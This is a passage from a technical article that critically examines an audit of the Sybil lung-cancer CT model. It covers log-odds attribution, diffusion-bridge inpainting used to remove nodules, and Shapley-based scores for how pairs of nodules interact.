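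Stretching doesn't change how a classifier ranks patients, so it doesn't change the AUC. Two classifiers with the same AUC can therefore produce shifts for the same nodule that differ by a factor of two. The larger shift correctly describes the classifier that produced it, but it doesn't mean this classifier depends more on nodules. Researchers would have to calibrate both models on the same patients before comparing their shifts. Differences in probability have this problem too, and they are also sensitive to $b$.

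Sobieski and colleagues return to probabilities when they want readers to judge how large a quantity is. They plot the stability of their scores in both log-odds and probabilities, because deviations are easier to interpret in probabilities. They also use probabilities to express the share of a patient's risk that comes from nodules.

### Averaging first or last

When a researcher fills the same hole several times, the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose two fillings give probabilities of 0.01 and 0.50.

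- Averaging the probabilities gives 0.255, and the log-odds of 0.255 are −1.07.
- The separate log-odds are −4.60 and 0, and their average is −2.30, which corresponds to a probability of 9%.

If the original scan scored 50%, its log-odds are 0, and the structure's shift is 1.07 by the first method and 2.30 by the second. When the fillings all score below 50%, averaging their log-odds gives the lower baseline, and so the larger shift for a removal, unless their scores are identical. The reverse holds when they all score above 50%.

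Zintgraf and colleagues average the probabilities. This matches Good's definition, which starts from not having seen the evidence. Averaging the log-odds instead treats each filling as a separate experiment and gives the mean shift across them, which is also reasonable but measures something different. Chang and colleagues define the missing region by averaging probabilities, but they optimise an objective that averages log-odds.

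The two methods also differ in how they handle a bad filling. Suppose an inpainter removes a nodule properly nine times, giving a probability of 1% each time, and regrows it once, giving 50%. The average probability is 5.9%, so a single failure makes the baseline nearly six times too high. Averaging the log-odds gives a baseline of 1.6%. But a filling with an extremely low probability, such as 0.0001%, can distort the average log-odds, while it hardly affects the average probability. Looking at the individual results is safer than relying on either average.

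The general formula that Sobieski and colleagues start from averages the log-odds, but in the Sybil audit they fill each nodule's place only once per explanation, so there is nothing to average. However, Sybil's developers average the outputs of five networks. The log-odds of that average generally differ from the average of the five log-odds, so an audit of the full model has to specify which one it uses.

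### More than two classes

Sybil's base risk has no competing classes, but many classifiers choose among several diagnoses. They usually do so with a softmax, which turns one raw score $z_k$ per class into probabilities that sum to 1. The log-odds of class $c$ are then

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}.$$

The second term contains every other class, so the log-odds of one diagnosis can change because of evidence for another. For example, a classifier with raw scores of 1 for tumour, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for normal gives tumour a probability of 42%. If a researcher inserts a hazy patch that raises the pneumonia score to 3 without changing the other two scores, the probability of tumour falls to 11% and its log-odds fall by 1.74.

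Zintgraf and colleagues found signs of this in photographs. In a picture of a cockatoo, the bird's face counted as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its body as evidence against. They suspected that the body resembled a white wolf, the network's second-ranked class. They also compared maps of raw scores with maps of probabilities. For a picture of an elephant, the network's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps for these classes looked much alike, since the same features support all three, but the probability maps differed, with the ears distinguishing the three kinds.

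The raw score $z_c$ is also flawed because it can rise without affecting the prediction. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It is better to compare two named classes using the difference $z_c - z_k$, which equals $\ln(p_c/p_k)$ and does not depend on any third class. In the example, the hazy patch shifts tumour against pneumonia by −2 and tumour against normal by 0. These two values describe the change much better than −1.74 does.

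Competing classes are a particular problem when an algorithm searches for the region to remove. Chang and colleagues found more artefacts when they searched for the smallest region whose removal lowered the score of the correct class. They suspect that the score is too easy to lower, because any change that favours one of the other 999 classes can lower it. They preferred to search for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the generative model fills in everything else.

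### Whether people understand the numbers

In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied how people read such scores. They built a tool that shows weights of evidence as bars and tested it with ten people who work with machine learning. On a scale from 0 to 7, the participants rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at 3.2 on average, and with the weight of evidence at 0.9. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they used the tool to explain how a model had sorted news articles into six categories.

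Most participants answered the questions correctly, but seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities (how likely each class is before the model sees the input), and most ended up ignoring or misusing them. In a medical setting, this would mean forgetting how rare the disease is, which a log-odds shift leaves out. Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. A reader of a nodule report could similarly take a negative shift to mean that the nodule is absent or shrinking.

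Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that log-odds come naturally to people, citing among other work a 1966 experiment in which people were less biased when they answered in log-odds than on a linear scale. Their own study can't confirm this because no group saw probabilities instead. It also included no doctors. They recommend testing whether the intended readers understand log-odds before using such explanations.

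Their tutorial told participants that weights up to 1.15 in size are "not worth mentioning", those up to 2.3 are "substantial", those up to 4.61 are "strong", and larger ones are "decisive". By this scale, a nodule that raises a patient's risk from 50% to 58% isn't worth mentioning, while one that raises it from 0.01% to 0.05% is substantial. They also mention a rule of thumb, which they attribute to Good, to display only weights above 2 in size. If the weights are in natural logarithms, this rule would hide the weight of a nodule that raised a patient's risk from 2% to 10%. The scale's labels describe the strength of evidence, and a radiologist who reads them as degrees of clinical importance could be badly misled.

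## Removing a structure by generative inpainting

The log-odds shift of a nodule depends on what replaces it in the edited scan. In the Sybil audit, a diffusion model fills the space with tissue that matches the surroundings. Sobieski and colleagues already know where each nodule is, so the model only has to fill in that region.

### From nodule to healthy tissue

The removal has five steps:

1. Cut a cube of 64 voxels per side out of the scan, with the nodule inside it. Each voxel measures 1 × 1 × 2 mm, so the cube covers 64 × 64 × 128 mm.
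2. Mask the nodule and set every masked voxel to zero on the model's intensity scale. This leaves a flat hole.
3. Let the model change the masked voxels in 100 small steps. At each step, a neural network takes the whole cube as input and predicts what the complete cube looks like. The masked voxels then move part of the way towards that prediction.
4. Put the cube back into the scan. Every voxel outside the mask still has its original value.
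5. Run Sybil on the edited scan.

If a patient has several nodules, the researchers need to fill each hole only once, and can then use any combination of fillings and original nodules.

An ordinary diffusion model generates an entire image from pure noise. A diffusion bridge starts from a damaged image, here the scan with a hole in it, and produces a complete one. The audit uses the version that Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2025) developed in *System-Embedded Diffusion Bridge Models*. Earlier bridges added noise to the whole image, including the known parts, and then had to remove it. The new version's equations include the mask, so only the missing part changes.

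They tested the new bridge on photographs of faces with some pixels masked. It reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, which is higher when pixel errors are smaller) of 30.4 decibels, against 27.4 for I2SB, the most similar earlier bridge. All their tests used two-dimensional images. For the audit, the researchers rebuilt the network to work in three dimensions.

### The equations of the bridge

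Let $x_t$ be the cube at time $t$, where $x_0$ is the complete cube and $x_1$ is the cube with the hole. The forward process turns the first into the second:

$$dx_t = F_t x_t\,dt + G_t\,dw_t.$$

In words, the change over a short time is a systematic pull, $F_t x_t$, plus random noise, $dw_t$, scaled by $G_t$. The reverse process turns the hole back into tissue:

$$dx_t = \left[F_t x_t - G_t G_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)\right]dt + G_t\,d\bar{w}_t.$$

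Here time runs backwards, and the one new term is the gradient $\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$, known as the score. It gives the direction in which the cube becomes more probable at that stage of the process. Nobody can calculate the score exactly for CT scans, so a neural network estimates it.

The same two equations cover many other diffusion models. What distinguishes this bridge is the choice of $F_t$ and $G_t$. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps the values of the masked voxels and sets all others to zero. Then

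$$F_t = \frac{d \log \alpha_t}{dt}\,P, \qquad G_t G_t^{\top} = \left(\frac{d\beta_t}{dt} - 2\beta_t \frac{d \log \alpha_t}{dt}\right)P.$$

Because of $P$, both are zero for voxels outside the mask, which therefore keep their values in both directions. Inside the mask,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The number $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original content that remains, and $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise.

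The audit uses a variant called the Schrödinger bridge, with a noise level $g$ that changes over time. If $g$ is constant, the formulas simplify to $\alpha_t = 1-t$ and $\beta_t = g^2 t(1-t)$. The original content then fades steadily, while the noise grows until halfway and then shrinks. With $g = 0.1$, a voxel that starts at 0.8 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05 halfway through, and is exactly 0 at the end.

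The reverse process becomes simple too. If $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current prediction of the complete cube, each step changes the masked voxels to

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t + \frac{\Delta t}{t}\,(\hat{x}_0 - x_t) + g\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon.$$

With 100 steps, the first step moves the values in the hole 1% of the way to the network's prediction, the step at the halfway point moves them 2%, and the last moves them all the way. The network makes a new prediction at every step, so a blood vessel that starts to form early can influence how the rest of the hole fills in.

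### Why the filling is usually healthy

In each round of training, the researchers took a random cube from the unlabelled NLST scans, masked part of it, moved it to a random time in the forward process and had the network predict the original. The network has 76 million parameters, and training took about 1,600 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

To generate a training mask, the procedure picks four to seven random points in the cube and adds up each voxel's distances to them. It then masks the voxels with the smallest totals, up to 40% of the cube, which produces a rounded blob without dents or spikes.

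From this training, the network learns what usually lies in a hole with given surroundings. Nodules take up so little of the lung that a randomly placed mask nearly always hides ordinary lung. During the audit every mask covers a nodule, but nothing in the network's input indicates this, so the network fills the hole with ordinary lung.

Inpainting removes a nodule only because the training masks were placed without regard to nodules. If the researchers had drawn the masks around nodules, the hidden content would always have been a nodule, and the network would have learned to fill masked regions with nodules.

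"Healthy" here means typical of the training scans, and the NLST recruited only heavy smokers. If the lung around the hole has emphysema, the inpainted tissue will probably have it too. That suits an audit of nodules, because other disease should stay in place, but it makes the same model unsuitable for removing emphysema.

The approach also fails when the lesion is common in the training images. In *CATCH*, Albertsen, Bjoernstrup and colleagues (2026) used BraTS, a public collection of brain MRI scans from people with tumours. They needed tumour labels to exclude the tumours from the training objective, and they trained their network to fill artificial holes in healthy parts of the same brains.

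The researchers also compared three sets of training masks: the fixed masks supplied with the data, tumour shapes moved to healthy tissue, and a mixture of 80% tumour shapes, 15% irregular blobs and 5% ellipsoids. They scored 75 held-out scans by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. The average scores were 0.756, 0.778 and 0.797, in that order. The mixture beat the moved tumour shapes on all three of their measures in 51 scans and lost on all three in 15. The versions also differed in how they sized, rotated and refreshed the masks, so the blobs may not explain the improvement.

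*LungMend* (2026) casts some doubt on training with random blobs. Its model corrects lung outlines in CT scans of severe tuberculosis, where segmentation software often leaves out diseased regions. The model recovered less of the diseased tissue when trained on random blobs than when trained on gaps that imitated the disease. This task differs from the audit's, and each version of the model was trained only once. Still, many malignant nodules have spiky edges, and the audit's model was never trained on holes of that shape.

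### Large nodules, crude masks and telltale surroundings

Sobieski and colleagues report that their model struggles with rare, unusually large nodules, and they suggest training on larger volumes. A 50 mm mass in the middle of the cube leaves 39 mm of tissue above and below it, but only 7 mm on each side within a slice, so the network has little to work from in those directions. This is a serious limitation because a cancer model should respond to a mass of that size. *M3Dsynth* (2023), a collection of manipulated CT scans for testing forgery detectors, mostly avoids removing large nodules and shrinks them instead, to make the manipulation less visible.

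A rough mask is a problem whether it is too narrow or too wide. A spherical mask that is 10% narrower than a spherical nodule leaves a shell containing 27% of the nodule's volume, which the network could use to reconstruct the rest. A mask that is too wide avoids this, but it also erases vessels or part of the lung's lining, and their effect on Sybil then counts towards the nodule's score. The scores from LUNA25, which uses spherical masks, are therefore less reliable than those from the internal scans.

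Inpainting a lesion, even with a perfect mask, leaves behind the changes the lesion has caused in its surroundings. Siddiqui, Tirunagari and colleagues (2025), in *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging*, give the example of a brain tumour that pushes the surrounding tissue aside. Earlier generative methods removed the tumour but left the tissue displaced. A lung tumour can pull the lining inwards, or block an airway so that the lung beyond it collapses.

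These remaining signs can lower the nodule's score in two ways. Sybil may respond to them directly, which raises its risk estimate for the scan without the nodule. They may also lead the inpainting network to fill the hole with something abnormal.

Siddiqui and colleagues generate a normal version of the entire chest X-ray from a text prompt, without a mask. This could also undo the secondary changes, but it loses the main advantage of a mask. If the heart or a rib also changes slightly, the shift in the classifier's output can no longer be attributed to one structure.

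### How closely the fillings match real tissue

Researchers cannot compare a scan whose nodule has been removed with a real nodule-free version, because no patient has both scans from the same moment. They can instead hide ordinary tissue, fill the hole and compare the result with the original. Sobieski and colleagues did this on 3,226 samples with blob masks. They compared their model with Lung-DDPM and MAISI-v2, two generative models for chest CT, and with two simple filling methods.

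| Filling | FID (lower is better) | Mean absolute error, Hounsfield units | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 17.613 | 424.1 | 0.040 |
| Mean value | 5.055 | 379.3 | 0.294 |
| Lung-DDPM | 14.373 | 235.6 | 0.661 |
| MAISI-v2 | 0.489 | 147.3 | 0.678 |
| The audit's bridge | 0.042 | 65.8 | 0.597 |

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how much two sets of images differ in the features a neural network extracts from them. The other two measures, voxel error and SSIM, compare each filling with its own original. The bridge has less than a tenth of MAISI-v2's FID and less than half its voxel error, but both rival models score better on SSIM. The reason isn't clear, but SSIM depends more on fine local patterns, so the bridge may get the density right more often than the exact course of the vessels.

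The comparison gives the bridge an advantage because it was trained on this task, with the same kind of mask. The other two models generate whole CT volumes. The researchers adapted them with RePaint, which restores the known voxels at each generation step, and had to pad the cubes to twice their width to fit these models. The results support using this bridge for the audit, but they are weak evidence that bridges are better inpainters in general.

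An average error of 66 Hounsfield units is small compared with the several hundred units between a solid nodule and healthy lung. However, random masks also cover muscle, bone and heart, so the error where a nodule used to be could be quite different.

### Lessons from brain tumours

Most research on removing lesions uses brain MRI. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies, of which 12 replaced diseased tissue with healthy-looking tissue. Most of the 12 removed brain tumours, and the results were mainly similarity scores like those in the table. The mammography studies mostly added lesions. Only two datasets appeared in more than one of the 60 studies, which makes the methods hard to compare.

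Zhang, Weng and Chen (2025) won that year's BraTS inpainting challenge with a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another, rather than a diffusion model. In *Robust 3D Brain MRI Inpainting with Random Masking Augmentation*, they trained the network to fill randomly placed holes, and it reached an SSIM of 0.919 on the final test set.

A simpler model can rank first because these measures favor cautious fillings. The average of several plausible fillings is fairly close to all of them, so its error is small wherever the vessels or folds were. Albertsen and colleagues observed this in their own model when they compared single fillings with combinations of three or five. The average of five ranked best for both versions trained on newly generated masks, but it took 29 minutes per scan, compared with about 6 for a single filling.

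But an average is blurrier than real tissue. A classifier that responds to texture could react to the blur, so the filling with the best similarity score may not be the best for an audit.

The scores also come only from healthy tissue. Albertsen and colleagues say that their results cannot establish whether a filling is correct for the patient at the tumour site. Average scores can also hide bad failures. *A Biophysically-Conditioned Generative Framework for 3D Brain Tumor MRI Synthesis* (2025) found that most of its fillings scored similarly, with a pronounced tail of poor ones. Someone explaining a single patient's result needs to know whether that patient's filling is one of the poor ones.

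### Two radiologists and forty cubes

Sobieski and colleagues also asked two radiologists to distinguish real from inpainted tissue in 40 cubes from NLST scans. In 20 cubes the tissue was healthy and untouched, and in the other 20 the model had replaced a nodule. The region to judge was always in the centre, with real tissue around it for comparison, so the radiologists did not have to search for it. Their accuracy was 0.57, which does not differ significantly from guessing.

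A test this small can rule out only a large ability to spot the fillings. An accuracy of 0.57 would fit 23 correct answers out of 40 (exact 95% confidence interval 41% to 73%), or 46 out of 80 if the figure pools both radiologists (46% to 69%). Radiologists are therefore unlikely to be right three times out of four, but they could well be right 65% of the time. If they were, a test with 40 answers would give a significant result less than half the time. A test with 80 independent answers would do so about 70% of the time, but two people judging the same cubes don't give fully independent answers.

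The radiologists also tended to answer "real", which the researchers take as confirmation that the fillings look good. This tendency suggests that obvious flaws were uncommon, but it also makes accuracy a poor measure of what the radiologists noticed.

Suppose a radiologist calls only seven cubes synthetic and is right about five of them. The radiologist has then classified 5 synthetic cubes and 18 real ones correctly, or 23 out of 40. That accuracy, 57.5%, is hardly better than guessing, even though a quarter of the removals looked wrong. Reporting the real and synthetic cubes separately would show whether something like this happened.

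### Traces that only a network might detect

A classifier may respond differently to the filling than to real tissue, even if the filling fools a radiologist. *CTForensics* (2026), which develops a detector for AI-generated CT slices, notes that the evidence of generation is often in subtle patterns of grey levels. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) made 30,000 images by removing lesions from chest X-rays, brain MRI and photographs of the retina, and used them to train and test another detector. Medical experts wrote guidelines for spotting such edits by signs such as uneven noise, unnatural boundaries and blood vessels that break off.

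Sybil was not trained to detect forgeries, so it may not respond to traces of inpainting that a forgery detector would find. But these traces could still change its risk estimate, for instance if a slightly smooth patch resembles tissue that affects the estimate.

The audit also tested whether inpainting itself affects Sybil's output. The researchers filled random regions of lung that contained no nodules and that Sybil's attention had not highlighted. These regions' contributions to the predicted risk were concentrated around zero. If inpainting left a trace that strongly affected Sybil, these edits should have changed its output too. I find this check more convincing than the reader study because it measures the response of the classifier under audit.

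It still doesn't cover the nodule sites themselves, where a leftover rim or distorted tissue could produce traces that don't occur in ordinary lung. Training a network to distinguish filled nodule sites from untouched lung would be one way to test for this. If the network did no better than chance on new patients, hidden traces would be much less of a concern.

### Repeating the removal

The standard deviations of the nodule scores across the audit's five repeated runs cluster close to zero. Sobieski and colleagues show them only as histograms, without an average or maximum, so readers have no single figure to compare with the size of a typical nodule's score.

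Some of this stability comes from the design of the bridge. At $t=1$ every masked voxel is zero, whatever the random seed. The pull in the forward equation becomes infinite at that point, so the reverse process must start slightly earlier, where a little noise remains. The noise along the rest of the path is also low. In the bridge paper, Sobieski and colleagues prove that the path inside the mask becomes deterministic as $g$ approaches zero, and in that limit all five runs would produce the same filling.

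The small spread shows that a nodule's score hardly depends on the random seed, so other researchers with the same model should get nearly the same result. It is much less informative about how the score depends on which healthy tissue fills the hole. A vessel that enters the hole on one side could continue straight through, branch or end there, but a low-noise bridge may produce nearly the same version every time.

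The bridge paper describes two other variants that start with random noise in the hole, which would probably produce more varied tissue. Comparing Sybil's scores across such fillings would show how much the choice of healthy tissue matters. If the scores varied, each nodule would need a range of scores instead of a single number.

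## Several structures in one scan: separate and joint effects

Many patients have more than one nodule. To explain the classifier's output on such a scan, a researcher could remove one nodule at a time, leaving the others in place, and record the shift in log-odds. The resulting scores are misleading when the classifier's response to one nodule depends on whether another is present.

Suppose a scan without nodules has log-odds of −3.0, and adding either of two nodules, or both, raises this to −0.5. Sybil's max pooling could produce roughly this pattern. Removing one nodule from the scan with both changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0, although together they raised the predicted risk from 5% to 38%. Now suppose instead that neither nodule has any effect alone, but the pair causes the same increase. Removing either one lowers the log-odds by 2.5, so the two scores add up to 5.0, twice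 the actual change.

Inserting the nodules one at a time into the nodule-free scan only reverses the errors. The redundant nodules get 2.5 each, and the nodules that affect the output only as a pair get 0. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs the classifier's output for combinations of nodules.

### Scoring every combination

Sobieski and colleagues call their method SHNAP, short for Shapley Nodule Attribution Profiles. For a scan with $N$ nodules, it has four steps:

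1. Inpaint each nodule once, which takes $N$ runs of the diffusion model.
2. Build one scan for every possible subset of the nodules. At each site, use the original voxels if the nodule is in the subset and the inpainted tissue if it isn't. This gives $2^N$ scans, including the original and one with no nodules.
3. Run Sybil on every scan and record the log-odds.
4. Use these scores to calculate a baseline, a main effect for each nodule and an interaction for each pair.

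A patient with five nodules needs five inpaintings and 32 runs of Sybil, one for each subset of the nodules, which takes little compute. But the number of runs doubles with each extra nodule, and 20 nodules would need over a million. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the effects in such cases from a sample of the subsets.

The result is a simple model of Sybil's log-odds $f$ for one patient:

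$$f \approx \mu + \sum_i \phi_i n_i + \sum_{i<j} \phi_{ij}\, n_i n_j.$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if nodule $i$ is in the scan and 0 otherwise. The baseline $\mu$ is the score of the nodule-free scan, $\phi_i$ is the main effect of nodule $i$, and $\phi_{ij}$ is the interaction between nodules $i$ and $j$.

The baseline can include more than healthy background, because an unmarked nodule stays in every version of the scan and its effect counts towards $\mu$. Nodules close together cause another problem. The diffusion model fills each site while the other nodules are still in place, so a neighbour in the same cube could influence the filling. SHNAP then reuses that filling in scans where both nodules are gone.

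### A worked example

Suppose a patient has two nodules, A and B, and Sybil gives these scores:

| Nodules in the scan | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| A only | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| B only | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| A and B | −0.5 | 37.8% |

The baseline score is −3.0. Adding nodule A alone raises it by 1.5, and adding nodule B alone raises it by 0.5. These are the main effects. If the nodules acted separately, the scan with both would score −3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0. It actually scores −0.5, so the interaction is +0.5.

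Removing one nodule at a time from the original scan would give A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. These scores add up to 3.0, but the nodules together raise the log-odds by only 2.5. The sum counts the interaction twice because removing either nodule also removes the interaction.

A positive interaction means that each nodule adds more to the classifier's score when the other is present. Fumagalli and colleagues give an example from a model that used latitude and longitude to predict house prices. Each coordinate seemed to raise the predicted price of a house, but latitude's own contribution almost vanished when the researchers separated out the interaction, because the model was using the two coordinates together to locate the house in San Francisco.

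A negative interaction indicates redundancy, as with two scars of the same infection.

Interactions also depend on the scale. If A and B had no interaction in log-odds, the scan with both would have log-odds of −1.0, or a probability of 26.9%. In probabilities, A alone adds 13.5 percentage points and B alone adds 2.9, but the pair adds 22.2. Someone working in probabilities would therefore report an interaction of about 6 points between two nodules that are additive in log-odds.

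### Shapley values and their extension to pairs

With two nodules, subtraction gives all the effects. With three, the interaction between A and B may depend on whether C is present, so the method has to average over both cases. SHNAP's averaging rule builds on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

To calculate a nodule's Shapley value, start from the nodule-free scan, add the nodules one by one and note how much the score changes when that nodule goes in. Then average this change over every possible order. If $v(T)$ is the score of the scan that contains only the nodules in the set $T$, and $|T|$ is the number of nodules in it, the Shapley value of nodule $i$ is

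$$s_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(N-1-|T|)!}{N!}\,\big[v(T \cup i) - v(T)\big].$$

In the example, A adds 1.5 if it is inserted before B and 2.0 if it is inserted after, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.75. B's is 0.75. Shapley values always add up to the total change in the score, which here is 2.5. Nodules that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a nodule that never changes the score gets zero.

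Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the nodules involved, so a reader who sees 1.75 and 0.75 can't tell that 0.5 of the 2.5 total exists only when both nodules are present. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that an input can even get a Shapley value of zero while being part of several interactions with opposite signs.

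Their solution, $n$-Shapley values, gives separate scores to groups of up to $n$ inputs. The Sybil audit uses $n=2$, so it scores single nodules and pairs. The interaction of a pair is the weighted average

$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{T \not\ni i,j} \frac{|T|!\,(N-2-|T|)!}{(N-1)!}\,\big[v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T)\big],$$

and the main effect is what remains of the Shapley value after subtracting half of each interaction that involves the nodule:

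$$\phi_i = s_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\phi_{ij}.$$

For A, this gives 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5, the same as before.

The formula printed in *Auditing Sybil* leaves out this last subtraction. It would give 1.75 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for the pair, which add up to 3.0 instead of 2.5. This is probably a misprint, because the model's close fit to Sybil's scores suggests that the software does the subtraction.

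### The least-squares claim

Sobieski and colleagues also say that $n$-Shapley values are the unique least-squares fit to the $2^N$ scores, meaning that no other baseline, main effects and pairwise interactions would give a smaller total squared error. Shapley values have a similar property, provided that some subsets are weighted more than others and the fit is exact for the nodule-free scan and the original, but the property doesn't extend to pairs in general.

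*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) derives the least-squares solution when the model includes interactions. If every subset counts equally, the solution is the Faith-Banzhaf index. With Shapley's weights and an exact fit on the empty and full sets, it is the Faith-Shap index. Fumagalli and colleagues state that Faith-Shap "neither yields SII nor k-SII", where k-SII is another name for $n$-Shapley values. They prove that, with four or more inputs, the pairwise SII terms solve a different least-squares problem, in which interactions are fitted to the errors left after fitting the Shapley values rather than together with the main effects.

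The mistake has little effect on the audit. All these methods give the same main effects and interactions if Sybil's scores contain no interactions among three or more nodules, and the differences can be small even if they do. For example, suppose the score rises by 1 only when all three of a patient's nodules are present. The $n$-Shapley model explains 81% of the variation among the eight scores, while the best possible pairwise model explains 86%. Because the $n$-Shapley model cannot fit better than the best pairwise model, the audit's measure of fit may understate how well a pairwise model can describe Sybil but cannot overstate it.

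### Testing whether nodules add up

Sobieski and colleagues hypothesise that a background term, main effects and pairwise interactions are enough to describe Sybil's output for a given scan. They test this with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \big(v(S) - \hat{v}(S)\big)^2}{\sum_S \big(v(S) - \bar{v}\big)^2},$$

where $v(S)$ is Sybil's log-odds for subset $S$, $\hat{v}(S)$ is the simple model's prediction and $\bar{v}$ is the average score. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit.

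On the LUNA25 test scans and the internal scans, main effects alone fitted perfectly in most cases, and the middle half of the $R^2$ values lay close together near 1. Adding pairwise interactions removed almost all the poor fits. Those that remained mostly involved unusually large nodules, which the diffusion model reconstructs badly. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support their hypothesis.

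However, many of these fits were guaranteed to be perfect, because the model had as many parameters as the scan had versions. A scan with one nodule has two versions, and the model has two parameters, a baseline and a main effect, so it would fit any classifier exactly. With two nodules there are four versions, and the model with interactions has four parameters, so it also fits exactly.

The table extends this to more nodules. It also gives the average $R^2$ that ordinary least squares would reach if the scores were drawn independently from a normal distribution.

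| Nodules | Versions of the scan | Numbers in model, main effects only | $R^2$ on random scores | Numbers in model, with pairs | $R^2$ on random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.43 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.27 | 11 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 0.16 | 16 | 0.48 |

Only scans with at least three nodules can test the pairwise model, and even three nodules test it weakly.

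Such scans are a minority in LUNA25. *The LUNA25 Challenge* reports 6,163 marked nodules in 4,069 scans, about 1.5 per scan. If every scan has at least one nodule, the remaining 2,094 nodules allow at most 26% of the scans to have three or more, and at least 49% must have exactly one. Sobieski and colleagues plot the nodule counts for both datasets but don't break the $R^2$ results down by count.

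The result for main effects is more informative, because main effects alone can fit poorly on any scan with two or more nodules. At least three-quarters of the $R^2$ values were close to 1. If half the scans had a single nodule, at least half of the others must also have fitted well. But if three-quarters had a single nodule, the result would follow from algebra alone.

$R^2$ can also be high when there is a substantial interaction. In the worked example, the Shapley values alone give an $R^2$ of 0.97, even though the interaction is as large as B's main effect. One dominant nodule can account for most of the variation, and a high $R^2$ then reveals little about how the smaller ones combine. Reporting the $R^2$ and the typical error in log-odds separately for scans with two, three, four and five nodules would help.

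Sobieski and colleagues also argue that a good fit would mean Sybil processes nodules independently of the background. The test can't show this, because every version of a patient's scan has the same background. A nodule could add 2.0 to the log-odds in a patient with clear lungs and 0.5 in a patient with emphysema, and the fitted model would still match both patients perfectly, with a different main effect for each.

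### The share of risk that comes from nodules

To compare patients, the audit defines the relative nodule contribution. This is the fraction of the predicted probability that disappears when every marked nodule is removed:

$$\text{RNC} = \frac{\sigma(f) - \sigma(\mu)}{\sigma(f)}.$$

In the worked example, the probability is 0.38 with both nodules and 0.05 without them. The relative nodule contribution is therefore about 87%.

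This share depends heavily on the background. The nodules in the example add 2.5 to the log-odds. If the baseline were 50% instead of 4.7%, the same addition would raise the prediction to 92%, and the nodules' share would be only 46%. The share cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit. If nodules reduce a prediction from 20% to 10%, their share is −100%.

In LUNA25, nodules contribute little to Sybil's prediction in most benign cases, with a long tail of higher contributions. The contributions in cancer cases form two clusters, one near zero. Sobieski and colleagues interpret the cluster near zero as evidence that Sybil's predictions often depend on the background instead of the known cancer. Nodules contribute more in the internal scans, in both benign and malignant cases.

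These distributions are the audit's best evidence on how common the problems are, because they cover whole datasets. But a contribution near zero can have other causes. Two nodules with opposite effects can cancel out, and LUNA25's crude masks can leave part of a tumour in the scan, where its effect counts as background. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the more severe disease in the internal scans, but the better masks there may also explain part of it.

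### Individual patients

The audit examines several patients in detail. To separate high-risk from low-risk predictions, it uses a threshold that catches at least 95% of cancers in the test scans. A threshold this cautious will produce many false alarms, and the explanations show which structures caused them.

| Diagnosis | Sybil's prediction | Share from nodules | What the explanation shows |
|---|---|---|---|
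| Benign | High risk | 60% | One large, dense nodule dominates |
| Benign | High risk | 78% | One nodule with a dense centre and a hazy surround dominates |
| Cancer | Risk far too low | 11% | Both nodules near the lung lining get little weight |
| Cancer | High risk | About 0% | The background accounts for the prediction |

Both false alarms are understandable. In the 60% case, the patient had five nodules. Sybil's score depended almost entirely on a suspicious one in the upper right lung, and two smaller nodules in the left lung contributed almost nothing. Radiological follow-up later showed the nodules to be stable, but that information wasn't available to Sybil. In the 78% case, the dominant nodule looked as if it could be either an invasive cancer or pneumonia.

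In later scans of the patient in the 78% case, the largest contribution moved over three years from the original nodule to a different one. Sobieski and colleagues call this a dangerous instability that makes the model untrustworthy, but the nodules may have changed between scans. If the original nodule was a healing infection, a lower score for it would be correct. A stronger test of instability would compare scans taken minutes apart, or check whether the scores changed while the nodules' size and density did not.

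In the missed cancer, Sybil ranked a nodule with spiky edges above a smoother one, as a radiologist might, but the two together raised the predicted risk by only about an eighth. Both were just beneath the pleura, the lining of the lung, where adenocarcinoma often develops. In another patient, Sybil gave almost no weight to a malignant nodule near the lining in consecutive yearly scans. These cases alone can't show that the location caused the weak responses, but Sybil also responded more weakly near the lining in the audit's insertion experiments.

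The correct prediction in the last row is the most surprising, because each nodule by itself counted as evidence against cancer. The interaction cancelled this out, leaving a total near zero. Removing the nodules one at a time could have made each seem like evidence *for* cancer. Suppose two nodules each have a main effect of −1 and their interaction is +2. The scan with both then scores the same as the scan with neither, but removing only one nodule from the original lowers the score by 1.

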